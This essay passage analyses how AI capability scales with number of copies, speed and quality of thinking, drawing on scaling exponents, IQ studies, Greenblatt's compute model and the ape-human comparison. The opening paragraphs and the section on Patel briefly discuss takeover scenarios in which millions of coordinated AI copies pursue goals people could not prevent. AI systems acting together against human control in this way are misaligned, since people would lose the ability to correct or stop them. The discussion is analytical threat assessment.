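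The number depends heavily on his assumptions. In the report he took his figures from, the central estimate of the cost of running a copy is ten times his, which would leave 30 million copies. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, finds his conclusion plausible but doubts that it requires so many copies. The argument depends more on the copies cooperating than on their exact number. Three hundred million people with the same goal would be powerful too, but people have never cooperated so closely on that scale.

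The phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work separately or together. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million such geniuses appear somewhere in the world around 2027 and take ten mental steps for every one of ours. He thinks a competent security adviser might call this the most serious threat in a century.

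Amodei's country combines large numbers with speed and much better thinking, so it shows little about what copying alone would do. A country of median adults in a data centre would be far less alarming. People also disagree about what such a country would mostly do. Amodei's earlier writing emphasised research, but Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that research and development produced only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. It predicts that AI will add more value by doing ordinary jobs, which employ many more people than research does.

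### Ten people or one fast person

Grace compares a group with a single mind that has the same advantage in speed. The group needs a task it can divide, and its members lose time communicating. The group also can't finish any one piece of work as quickly as the fast mind.

Her example is looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who thinks and acts ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately find it only a bit sooner than one. Suppose a search takes one person 5 to 15 minutes, depending on luck. The fast person needs one minute on average, and the quickest of the ten needs about six. Identical copies might do even worse, because they would tend to try the same searches in the same order.

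Communication becomes harder as a group grows. Ten workers form 45 pairs, but a million form about 500 billion, so they can't all talk to each other. A hierarchy solves this problem but makes the group slow to change its mind. Grace points out that a shop assistant can stop a thief immediately, but only because the company has already spent months or years deciding what its staff should do.

She concludes that a comparably fast mind should do at least as well as a group at anything the group can do. She raises the counterexample that people in a group know different things and approach problems differently, but answers that one fast mind could also try different approaches at different times. That seems right if the mind can change its approach, since at ten times human speed it would also have time to study ten subjects. But the counterexample hardly applies to copies of one AI, since they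 share the same blind spots.

Even different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reported that two agents with different models, instructions or tools could perform as well as 16 identical ones. Developers can therefore make copies more varied, for example by giving each one different documents to study, but they have to do it deliberately.

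A large group can act more intelligently than most of its members. In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move over the internet. He won, but only after 62 moves and one of the hardest games of his career. Most people in the crowd could not have played nearly as well alone. The crowd had a day to think about each move, and strong young players advised it. Much of its strength came from a few good players whose analysis the others followed, an advantage that 50,000 identical beginners would not have had.

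Bostrom would call a sufficiently capable group a collective superintelligence, and Legg and Hutter's definition would count the group as a single agent with its own score. On either view, adding copies can increase intelligence, though not the quality of thinking. Whether we call the gain intelligence or just capability, its size depends on how well the work can be divided among the copies.

### What a thousand copies are worth

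As a simple rule, N workers produce about N^k times as much as one worker, where k is usually below 1. A thousand workers would produce a thousand times as much as one worker if k were 1, and no more than one worker if k were 0.

| Copies | k = 0.4 | k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 workers' output | 5 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 126 |
| 1 million | 251 | 15,800 |

At k = 0.4, each of the thousand copies contributes less than 2% of what it would produce alone. To match one mind that thinks 100 times as fast, an operator would need about 720 copies if k is 0.7 and 100,000 if k is 0.4, and no number of copies would be enough if the work is strictly sequential.

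The exponent also makes the benefit of adding a given number of workers depend on how many there are already. Doubling a workforce multiplies its output by 1.3 at k = 0.4 and by 1.6 at k = 0.7, whether it starts with ten workers or ten million.

The economist Charles Jones included an exponent of this kind in a 1995 model of research, to allow for researchers who duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Nobody has measured it well, and figures from different sources measure different things:

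- **Labour in the whole economy:** Epoch uses an exponent of about 0.6, so ten times as many workers would produce four times as much with the same buildings and machines. Economists infer this from workers' share of income, and it describes small changes much better than thousandfold ones.
- **Research and economic output:** Epoch derives an exponent of about 0.3 from the work of Bloom and colleagues. A thousand times as much research would eventually make the economy about eight times as large.
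- **Cities:** Luís Bettencourt and colleagues found in 2007 that patents grow with a city's population to the power 1.27, so larger groups seem to do better per person. But the number of inventors grows almost as fast, with an exponent of 1.25, so larger cities mostly have more inventors rather than more productive ones.

The right exponent, k, must also vary by task. It is close to 1 for a million translators who each have a separate letter to translate, but may be close to 0 for a million mathematicians who all need the same missing idea.

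### More researchers, harder problems

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the number of researchers with the progress they made. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end of their data, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed. Research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, had fallen by a factor of 41.

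Applying the N^k rule directly to these figures would give a k below zero, which implausibly implies that adding researchers slows progress. The more likely explanation is that the remaining problems are harder, so the same progress now takes more researchers. But historical data can't easily separate this effect from researchers getting in each other's way, because the problems became harder while the number of researchers was rising.

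A physicist in the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 5* described how experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, became harder. The first ones needed little more than a sheet and a few wires, and they won a Nobel Prize. Some years later, a publishable experiment might require two perfect sheets with another material between them and wires in exact positions. Another participant blamed the organisation of science, since researchers can't read most of what others publish. The physicist replied that if organisation were the main problem, cutting science back to its size in the 1700s would hardly slow it down, which seems very doubtful.

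AI copies would face the same hard problems as people. They might get in each other's way less than people do, because they can pass on what they learn directly. But they might also do so more, because they are likely to have the same ideas at the same time. So k could be higher or lower for copies than for people.

The size of individual teams may matter too. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They called a paper disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the older work it built on. Small teams tended to produce more disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas, even when the same person worked in teams of different sizes. The detection of gravitational waves fits this pattern. About a thousand scientists signed the 2016 paper that confirmed a prediction Albert Einstein had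 made alone a century earlier.

This finding doesn't show that large teams are less useful. Nobody could have built the detectors alone, and large teams cost more, so they may choose safer projects. Citations are also an imperfect measure of new ideas. If the finding applies to AI, an operator with a million copies could split them into 300,000 small teams, but someone would then have to read all their results.

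### When more AI agents help

An experiment can vary the size and structure of a team of AI agents while holding other things fixed, which is almost impossible with human researchers. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on four sets of tasks, giving each arrangement a similar amount of computing power.

Teams helped most with analysing companies' finances, where one agent could look at revenue while another looked at costs. A team with a central coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On web searches, the best team scored only 9% higher. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, in which every step changes the materials available for the next, all the teams scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Teams also helped less when a single agent was already fairly good. Mistakes multiplied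 much more in teams whose members worked independently than in teams with a coordinator to check them.

Anthropic reported a larger gain in June 2025. A lead agent that sent other agents to search for information scored 90% higher on the company's research test than a single agent. It did well on questions that are easy to divide, such as finding all the board members of a long list of companies. But Anthropic's multi-agent systems typically used almost four times as many tokens as single agents, so some of the gain probably came from the extra tokens rather than from teamwork.

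Programming is harder to divide. *CooperBench* (2026) asked two agents to add different features to the same program and let them message each other. Their success rate was about 30% lower on average than when one agent added both features. The agents often failed to tell each other what they were doing, or didn't do what they had promised.

A project at Anthropic shows how much the division of work matters. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini described how 16 copies of Claude wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The copies made good progress while there were many separate tests to pass. But when they tried to compile Linux, a large operating system, they all ran into the same fault, and each one fixed it and overwrote the others' work, so 16 copies were no more useful than one. Carlini then divided the job differently. He used an existing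 compiler for most of the files so that each copy could look for faults in a different part, which let them work in parallel again.

Most of these experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better, which would increase k for jobs such as programming.

### Ten copies or a million

Ten copies of an AI at the level of a human expert would be useful but not very impressive. They would be like a small team of specialists with similar training, producing perhaps two and a half to five times as much as one copy. At Epoch's 2025 costs, ten eight-hour days of software work would cost between $80 and $800, so a small company could afford a team that only larger companies can afford now. The team would still fail at any problem that a good expert couldn't solve with time to think.

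A million copies of the same expert would be very impressive at work that is easy to divide. They could check every line of a country's public software, or read every paper in medicine and test its statistics. No existing organisation could do this in a reasonable time, so some of this work would count as previously out of reach, even though a single expert could do any part of it.

The effect on research would depend on where the copies worked. UNESCO counted about nine million researchers worldwide in 2018. A million copies spread across all fields would raise research output by only about 4% to 8% under the N^k rule. Epoch puts the combined staff of the leading AI companies in 2025 at about 10,000. Adding a million copies there would multiply the workforce by about 100 and its output by 6 to 25. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the copies would need many of the same chips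 as their experiments.

A million copies of a median adult would do much less for science, because adding people without the relevant training would help with few of the problems scientists face. The copies could answer telephones, process insurance claims and keep accounts at any hour, and at a low enough price they might change office work more than a few geniuses would.

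## Thinking better: what a little more ability achieves

Quality of thinking is how good a mind's ideas and judgements are for a given speed, memory and number of copies. A better thinker sees which facts matter and realises sooner that an approach won't work.

A well-known puzzle shows how thinking better differs from thinking faster. A chessboard with two opposite corners removed has 62 squares, and the puzzle is to cover them with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. The full board has nearly 13 million complete coverings and far more partial ones that can't be completed, so trying arrangements one by one could take a person years. But each domino covers one black and one white square, and opposite corners have the same colour. Removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work.

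This argument takes a minute to follow, requires hardly any memory, and also works for larger boards. Someone who missed it would have to search through the possible arrangements, and their number grows exponentially with the size of the board. Thinking 100 times as fast would therefore let them search only a slightly larger board. Enough speed could replace the idea in principle, but it would take far more than 100 times human speed.

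The best evidence on what slightly better thinking achieves comes from comparing people with different IQ scores. But IQ tests also reward speed and working memory, so comparing people whose scores differ by one standard deviation (SD) probably overstates what better ideas alone would add.

### One SD at an ordinary job

In 1998, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between general ability tests and job performance at 0.51. At that correlation, workers one standard deviation (SD) above average in ability would perform about half an SD above average. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lowered the estimate to 0.31, and *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lowered it to 0.23.

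The dispute is mainly about a correction for restricted range. Suppose an employer hires only applicants who score in the top half on a test. The standard deviation of their scores is only 0.6 times that of all the applicants, so the test seems to predict less than it does. Researchers can correct for this by multiplying the correlation by up to about 1.67.

But in about 80% of the studies, researchers tested people who already had the job. Employers had usually chosen these people in other ways, such as by interview, which hardly narrows the range of test scores, so the right correction is generally less than 10%. Earlier analysts had applied the large correction to all the studies, which could raise an observed correlation of 0.24 to 0.40, rather than to 0.26 at most.

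Some psychologists reject the revision. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the larger corrections, and another critic objects that the revised figure doesn't account for differences in job complexity.

The practical difference is small on any of these estimates. If ability and performance follow normal curves, a worker who scores one SD higher than a colleague will outperform that colleague 57% of the time at a correlation of 0.23, 59% at 0.31, and 66% at 0.51. Most managers would have trouble noticing such an advantage. However, these studies leave out people who never got the job, and most rely on supervisors' ratings, which can't show whether a very able accountant might have invented a better way to keep accounts.

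### Differences within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971, has followed more than 5,000 very able people. Most took the SAT, an American university entrance exam, at 12 or 13. Few had learned much algebra, so they had to work out for themselves how to solve many of the problems.

*Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reports that about 30% of children who scored at least 500 in mathematics or verbal reasoning (the top 1 in 200) had earned a doctorate 20 years later, compared with 50% of those who scored at least 700 (the top 1 in 10,000). About 1% of the whole American population had a doctorate, counting degrees in law and medicine. The two cut-offs are about 1.1 SD apart on a normal curve, so one more SD at this level seems to raise the share with doctorates by more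 than half.

*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) compared the top and bottom quarters of over 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability. RIOT IQ's *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence?*, a page from a test company, gives the odds ratios as 3.6 for earning a doctorate, 3.0 for holding a patent and 2.3 for having a top-5% income. Odds ratios exaggerate differences in common outcomes. If 25% of the bottom quarter had earned a doctorate, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 54% of the top quarter had, or roughly twice as many.

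These results contradict the popular belief that extra ability stops mattering above some threshold. Ordinary tests can make it look as if there is a threshold because they are too easy for the ablest people. By the end of secondary school, both quarters scored near the SAT's maximum, so a study using those scores would have found little difference in ability between them. Universities couldn't easily have used the scores to tell them apart either, so admissions probably don't explain the gap.

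The sample is also unusual because the children joined through talent searches and some took special courses, so others with the same ability might achieve less. High scores may have brought encouragement too. Comparing participants with one another reduces these problems but doesn't remove them.

Even in this group, most people didn't become inventors or professors. Of 320 participants in the top 1 in 10,000, 15% held a patent and 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university. The study also followed graduate students from leading American science departments, and 27% of them had patents. These students had already chosen careers in which people often invent things, and that choice evidently mattered more than an extraordinary test score at age 12.

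### Inventors and top earners

Finland tested most young men for military service for decades, so its data don't depend on who joins a talent search, and economists can link the scores to patents and earnings. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) reports that about 7% of men with the highest score on a test of visual and spatial reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1% of men below the median. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that IQ accounted for 66% of the variation that their model of who becomes an inventor could explain, and parents' education for 16%, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017). These percentages are shares of the explained variation, not of all the differences between inventors and others.

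The link between ability and earnings is less clear. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a conscription test. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige between jobs such as doctor, judge and member of parliament were also unrelated to ability.

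Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö found no such plateau in data on more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. According to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), ability rose most steeply with earnings among the highest earners. In his earlier note on the Finnish data, Terviö could not explain why the Swedish results were different.

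Even in Finland, the top 1% of earners averaged only about the 80th percentile in ability. A moderate correlation between ability and earnings would produce roughly this result. If the correlation were 0.4 and both followed normal curves, the top 1% of earners would average 2.7 SD above the mean in earnings but only 1.1 SD above it in ability. The rest of their advantage comes from other things, and the Swedish researchers told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck and social background probably matter a great deal.

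Looking only at successful people can also hide the value of an ability. Height is a poor predictor of which professional basketball players are best, because shorter players reach that level only if they are exceptionally good in other ways. Similarly, someone who reached the top of a company with less ability than the other executives must have had more of something else. The Swedish study measured the ability of the highest earners, not how earnings change with ability. Terviö did examine how earnings change with ability, using the Finnish data, and found that they rose all the way up, slightly faster near the top.

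Pay is also a poor measure of what people achieve. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018) found that pay in finance had risen sharply with no sign that its workers had become more talented.

### Why a few scientists produce so much

Test designers make IQ scores follow a normal curve, but scientific output is far more unequal. In 1926, Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists who publish n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 scientists with one paper, about 25 have two and about one has ten.

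William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, suggested in 1957 why some scientists publish far more than others. A scientist has to find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop, and write it up. Shockley listed eight such factors and assumed that they multiply. Someone 50% better than a colleague at all eight would then publish about 26 times as many papers (1.5^8).

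If Shockley was right that output is the product of eight factors, small advantages can matter a great deal when they apply to every part of a job. A mind 10% better at all eight would produce 2.1 times as much, while one 10% better at a single factor would produce only 10% more. An AI with uneven abilities would therefore gain much less from its strengths than one slightly better at everything. But several of the factors depend on persistence rather than the quality of thinking, so better thinking alone might not improve all eight.

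Output also becomes unequal because success brings grants, students and collaborators, which lead to more success. Two equally able scientists may end up with very different careers after one of them gets a lucky result. Fame exaggerates the difference because credit goes to whoever is first. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace discovered natural selection independently, so without Darwin the world might have had the theory only a little later.

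### Above the best human

No one has met a person better than the best human, so estimates of what such a mind could do have to extrapolate. Ryan Greenblatt made one in 2025, in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. He considers a company whose AIs have fully automated AI research and are improving their own algorithms. He guesses that each tenfold rise in effective compute would give:

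- **Copies:** 3 times as many.
- **Speed:** 1.25 times as fast.
- **Quality:** either a 20-fold better rank within a profession or about 1.2 SD.

Going from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement in rank. Greenblatt extends the scale beyond first place by imagining additional Earths. A mind ranked ten times better than our best engineer would match the best engineer across ten Earths.

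He guesses that the AIs would start as 20,000 copies, each roughly as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher and working at 50 times human speed. The table shows what the model implies for AI research.

| | Start | After one tenfold rise | After six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 60,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 63 times | 200 times |
| Quality by rank | 10th best | Best of 2 Earths | Best of 10 million Earths |
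| Quality by SD | 0.5 SD below the best human | 0.7 SD above | 6.7 SD above |

After one tenfold rise, the AIs would do 3.75 times as much thinking in total and have slightly better ideas than any human researcher. Measured by rank, the gain in quality would hardly be noticeable, since the best researcher on a second Earth would probably be much like the best on ours.

Greenblatt's median guess for the first year after full automation is six tenfold increases, or a million-fold increase overall. The AIs would then do as much thinking as 4 billion researchers, each better than any human. He rounds several of these figures up. For example, tripling the number of copies six times multiplies it by 729, which he rounds to 1,000.

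### Best of a million Earths, or far more

The two measures of quality diverge because each additional SD increases rarity by a larger factor than the one before. On a normal curve, about 1 person in 6 is at least one SD above the mean, 1 in 44 is at least two SDs above, and 1 in 741 is at least three. Going from four SDs to five makes a person about 110 times rarer, and going from ten to eleven about 40,000 times rarer.

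In the rank version, each tenfold rise divides the share of people who are better than the AI by 20, wherever it starts, so n rises divide it by 20^n. In the SD version, each rise adds 1.2 to the AI's level, z. The share of people above that level falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), so each rise reduces it by a larger factor than the one before.

A gain of 1.2 SD improves rank about 20-fold for someone already 1.5 SD above the mean, but about 500-fold for a researcher close to the best in a field of 2 million people. Small differences in the first step become enormous after six. Greenblatt assumes that the AIs start at about 100th best in fields other than AI research. After six steps, the rank version puts them at the level of the best person from a million Earths. The SD version puts them about 11 SD above the median of the field, the level of the best person from more than 10^21 Earths.

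Greenblatt prefers to measure ability by rank near the top of the human range and by standard deviations (SDs) beyond it. His main example is the board game Go. He thinks the best Go program that anyone could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, although it would be only 3 to 8 tenfold rises beyond the first program to beat the human champion. Three rises in the rank version would reach only the best of 8,000 Earths. He also warns against taking the extra Earths literally, because human brains probably can't exceed the median by more than 7 to 9 SDs.

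His figure of 1.2 SD is based partly on exams that people also take. GPT-4 scored about one SD higher than GPT-3.5, with gains ranging from 0.5 SD on the SAT to 1.9 SD on a calculus exam. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5. Three successive OpenAI reasoning models each scored about one SD higher than the one before on programming and mathematics contests, apparently with about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

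Comparing human brains gives a higher estimate. People whose brains are one SD larger (about 12% by volume) have IQs about 0.3 SD higher on average. If that relationship held for a brain ten times normal size, which is about 20 SD larger, IQ would be 6 SD higher. Greenblatt gives this estimate less weight than the past gains of AI models, because he expects automated AI research to roughly continue that trend, at least at first. He adds that 6 SD may be too high, since ageing and genes could affect both brain size and IQ.

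### Fifty IQ points for ten times the compute

A 2026 estimate suggests a much larger gain for each tenfold rise in effective compute than Greenblatt's 1.2 SD, or 18 IQ points. AI models typically go from solving 10% of a benchmark to solving 90% as effective compute grows tenfold. For a typical IQ question, people's chance of answering correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. If these curves measure the same thing, a tenfold rise in effective compute is worth about 50 points, or 3.3 SD.

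The estimate is very rough, with a proposed range of 25 to 100 points. Leading AI models' scores on one offline IQ test rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in mid-2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. That rate matches Greenblatt's figure if effective compute grew tenfold a year. The reply is that uneven abilities hold down a model's total score.

Critics object that benchmark curves reflect how people design benchmarks as well as how AI improves. Designers choose questions that models can't yet answer but might soon. Scores on any fixed test must also level off as they approach 100%. So the curves might look similar however fast AI improves.

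This seems a serious objection to the number 50. A benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, so the width of its curve depends on the mixture, while the IQ curve describes a single question. A better approach would be to measure how models' chances of answering individual questions correctly rise with effective compute. Greenblatt's exam comparison avoids part of this problem because it uses the actual spread of human scores, but exam scores also depend on knowledge.

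With effective compute growing tenfold a year, an AI would gain six standard deviations in under two years if each tenfold increase added 50 points, or in five years if it added 18. Both rates come from models that were learning largely from what people had written, so progress might slow once models have to go beyond that.

The curve for a single IQ question also suggests what extra ability does for hard problems. At a 10% chance, there is one success for every nine failures, so the odds of success are 1/9. At a 90% chance they are 9, which is 81 times as high. If that takes 50 IQ points, then

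odds after the gain = odds before × 81^(points gained / 50)

One SD (15 points) multiplies the odds by about 3.7, and six SD (90 points) by about 2,700.

| Chance of solving the problem | With one more SD | With six more SD |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 16% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 73% |
| 1 in a million | 4 in a million | 0.3% |

For a very hard problem, one more standard deviation of ability would help as much as three or four independent attempts. These figures assume that the curve continues far beyond the range where psychologists have good data, and that research problems behave like test questions. A researcher who lacks an essential fact won't solve the problem no matter how able they are.

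### The physicists are not running the world

Sceptics point out that the people with the highest test scores are rarely the most accomplished or powerful. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument about power in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026). He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, much as Legg and Hutter do. Someone objected that this definition would make Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin the most intelligent people alive, and Patel adds that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person in history.

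If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, powerful people are not the most intelligent. "The physicists are not running the world," Patel writes. He argues that power comes mainly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to work together. Games such as Go reward strategic reasoning, so they are misleading about how people gain power. Training an AI to write excellent programs would not give it the authority of a president.

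Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who built early high-pressure steam engines and died poor, though Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that a country's success is more closely related to its average IQ than a person's success is to their own IQ. That comparison is weak evidence, because the data for many countries are poor and wealth can raise test scores through better schools and health. Patel expects automated companies to outcompete human ones, but doesn't expect a single AI to outthink everyone.

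Part of the sceptical argument rests on a statistical mistake. The most able people are bound to be rare among successful people because there are so few of them. Half of the children in the top 1 in 10,000 for ability earned doctorates, 50 times the usual rate. But even if everyone that able earned doctorates at that rate, they would make up only about 1 in 200 people with doctorates.

Tests also miss some kinds of ability. In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman used a highly verbal IQ test to select gifted children for a long-term study. He rejected two future winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley. A test of mathematical reasoning would probably have identified them.

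A reply to Patel's essay argues that AI could combine abilities usually found in different people, such as a great physicist's understanding of what physics makes possible and a president's understanding of politics. If thousands of copies of such an AI pursued the same goals, they might find ways to achieve them that people could not prevent. The reply is persuasive about what such a group could plan, but it assumes that the copies would cooperate closely and have chances to act.

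Patel's distinction between intelligence and power seems right, and it matters most for an AI's effect on the world. An AI needs no authority to prove a theorem that nobody else could, but it could reform a country's taxes only if people with authority acted on its advice or gave it authority of its own.

### One SD or six

An AI one standard deviation (SD) better than a median adult would not be impressive, because more than a billion people already think that well. An AI one SD better than an expert who is two SDs above the population median would be at a level that about 11 million people reach. In most jobs, this second AI would be like a colleague who is right slightly more often. Its advantage would be easier to see in research and invention, since even among the top 1% in ability, the top quarter have about three times the odds of holding a patent.

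An extra standard deviation of ability would matter more if the AI started out as able as the best person in a field. It could then have ideas that nobody alive was likely to have. Even so, if that person had a 5% chance of solving a famous problem, the AI's chance would be only about 16%.

An advantage of six SD would be impressive from any starting point. A median adult with that advantage would rival the most intelligent people alive, though still without an expert's training. If an expert had a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, an AI six SD better than the expert would probably solve it. It might often find a shortcut, like the colours of the chessboard, where people see only a long search. This conclusion is less certain than the one for a one-SD advantage, because Greenblatt accepts that returns could fall sharply just beyond the human range.

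The effect on ordinary work would probably be much smaller. If the correlation of 0.31 between ability and job performance held that far, an average worker who gained six SD of ability would outperform about 97% of colleagues. An accountant that good would be excellent, but most companies have already come across one. In politics and forecasting, the AI might be only a little better than today's experts if they lack authority or information rather than ability.

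## What the gap between apes and humans shows

One more standard deviation (SD) of ability makes little difference in most human jobs, but those comparisons are all between people, whose brains are very similar. The best-known argument that a small improvement in a mind can have vast effects compares two species:

1. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and is built in much the same way.
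2. Humans have reshaped the planet, and chimpanzees have not.
3. So a modest improvement in a mind can have enormous effects.
4. So a mind slightly beyond ours might have enormous effects too.

The argument is mainly associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who complained in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that people picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein. His own line has the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left, with the last two close together, and continues far to the right. He pointed out that the village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts, and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of them was the genius. When he showed the picture at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter replied that Einstein should be far to the right.

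Yudkowsky (2013) made the case in more detail in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it kept producing large gains through changes to our ancestors' brains, with no sign that each gain took longer than the last. He saw no reason for the gains to stop at the human level.

### How modest was the improvement?

"Modest" is a strange description of a tripling in brain size. Among people, one SD of brain size is about 12% by volume, so a threefold difference is nearly 10 SD, though this measures size and not ability.

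Yudkowsky puts the difference in brain size at about fourfold, but thinks most of the improvement came from changes in how the brain works. He argues that organs can grow quickly when selection favours it, so if enlarging an early ancestor's brain had been enough, evolution would have produced humans much sooner.

Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If our ancestors had already been clever enough for their way of life, a more efficient brain design would have let the brain shrink and save energy. Their brains grew instead, so extra brain tissue must have become more worthwhile as the design improved. This is reasonable evidence that returns did not collapse on the way to the human level. But he accepts that it provides almost no numbers, and that selection for still larger brains has apparently been weak in recent evolution. Neanderthals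 may have had larger brains than we do.

The two species have also been evolving separately for about six million years, or about 240,000 generations of 25 years each. Because the change took that long and altered the brain's design as well as its size, it looks more like a large step in quality than a small one.

### Apes and two-year-olds

If humans are simply better thinkers than apes, they should be better at every kind of thinking. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. The tasks took each participant three to five hours. Some were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved, and others were social, such as working out what someone was trying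 to do. The table shows the results overall and for four of the tasks.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
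| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children did far better than the chimpanzees on the social tasks. They did no better on the physical tasks, even though a child of that age already has a brain more than twice as large as an adult chimpanzee's. Tomasello and Moll (2010) argue that if humans differed from chimpanzees only in having more computing power, the children would have been ahead by a similar margin on both kinds of task.

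Much of the children's social lead over the chimpanzees comes from one task, which tests learning by watching. Without it, the lead would fall from 38 percentage points to about 20. But that task may well be the most important one, because a species that learns by watching can keep what its cleverest members discover.

The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence against general intelligence. First, the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the children matched them at a quarter of their age. Ten-year-old humans would have easily outscored them, and the results can't show how much of that advantage comes from teaching and how much from a maturing brain. Second, the children were better at three of the four tasks about cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the special human ability might be a more general one for understanding hidden causes, including other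 people's thoughts.

### Culture or brainpower

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their dominance to knowledge that builds up over generations, and that even clever individuals do badly without it. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for thousands of years. The explorers ate plenty of nardoo, a local fern, but they didn't know how to prepare it to remove an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and they grew weaker and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

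History also suggests that brainpower alone was not enough for humans to transform the planet. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and people began farming only about 10,000 years ago. For the roughly 97% of our existence before that, people with brains much like ours lived in small groups and had far less effect on the planet than we do now.

*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) also finds signs of invention, reasoning and self-awareness in many species. It concludes that complex language is the only essential ingredient of human achievement that animals lack.

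In *How Smart Are Humans?*, the AI researcher Joar Skalse uses this to object to Yudkowsky's argument. Humans may have an inborn ability to use complex language and otherwise be only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates. Skalse thinks this would fit the evidence roughly as well as the idea that we are vastly more intelligent. If it is true, there would be no second jump of the same kind, because a species can acquire language only once. AI development might then produce "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

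He also mentions children who grew up among animals and seemed no better than animals at solving problems. This evidence is very weak because the cases are few and badly documented, and many of the children had suffered severe neglect or may have had disabilities from birth.

One reply is that communication is itself a part of intelligence. Researchers have tried for decades to teach apes language, and the apes have learned signs and symbols but nothing like human grammar. A lack of teaching therefore doesn't explain why chimpanzees have no language. Yudkowsky doubts that chimpanzees would ever understand linear algebra, even if brain implants let them pass skills directly to one another for a million years. On this view, some improvement in individual minds came first and made culture possible.

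Both sides can be right, because a small improvement in individuals might be what starts a culture growing. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) points out that if each generation copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill lasts about 10 generations on average, compared with about 20 if they copy it correctly 95% of the time.

A simple model shows why this could matter so much. Suppose that for every 15 skills a group has, it invents one new skill each generation. If it passes on each existing skill with probability p, the number of skills is multiplied each generation by

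p + 1/15

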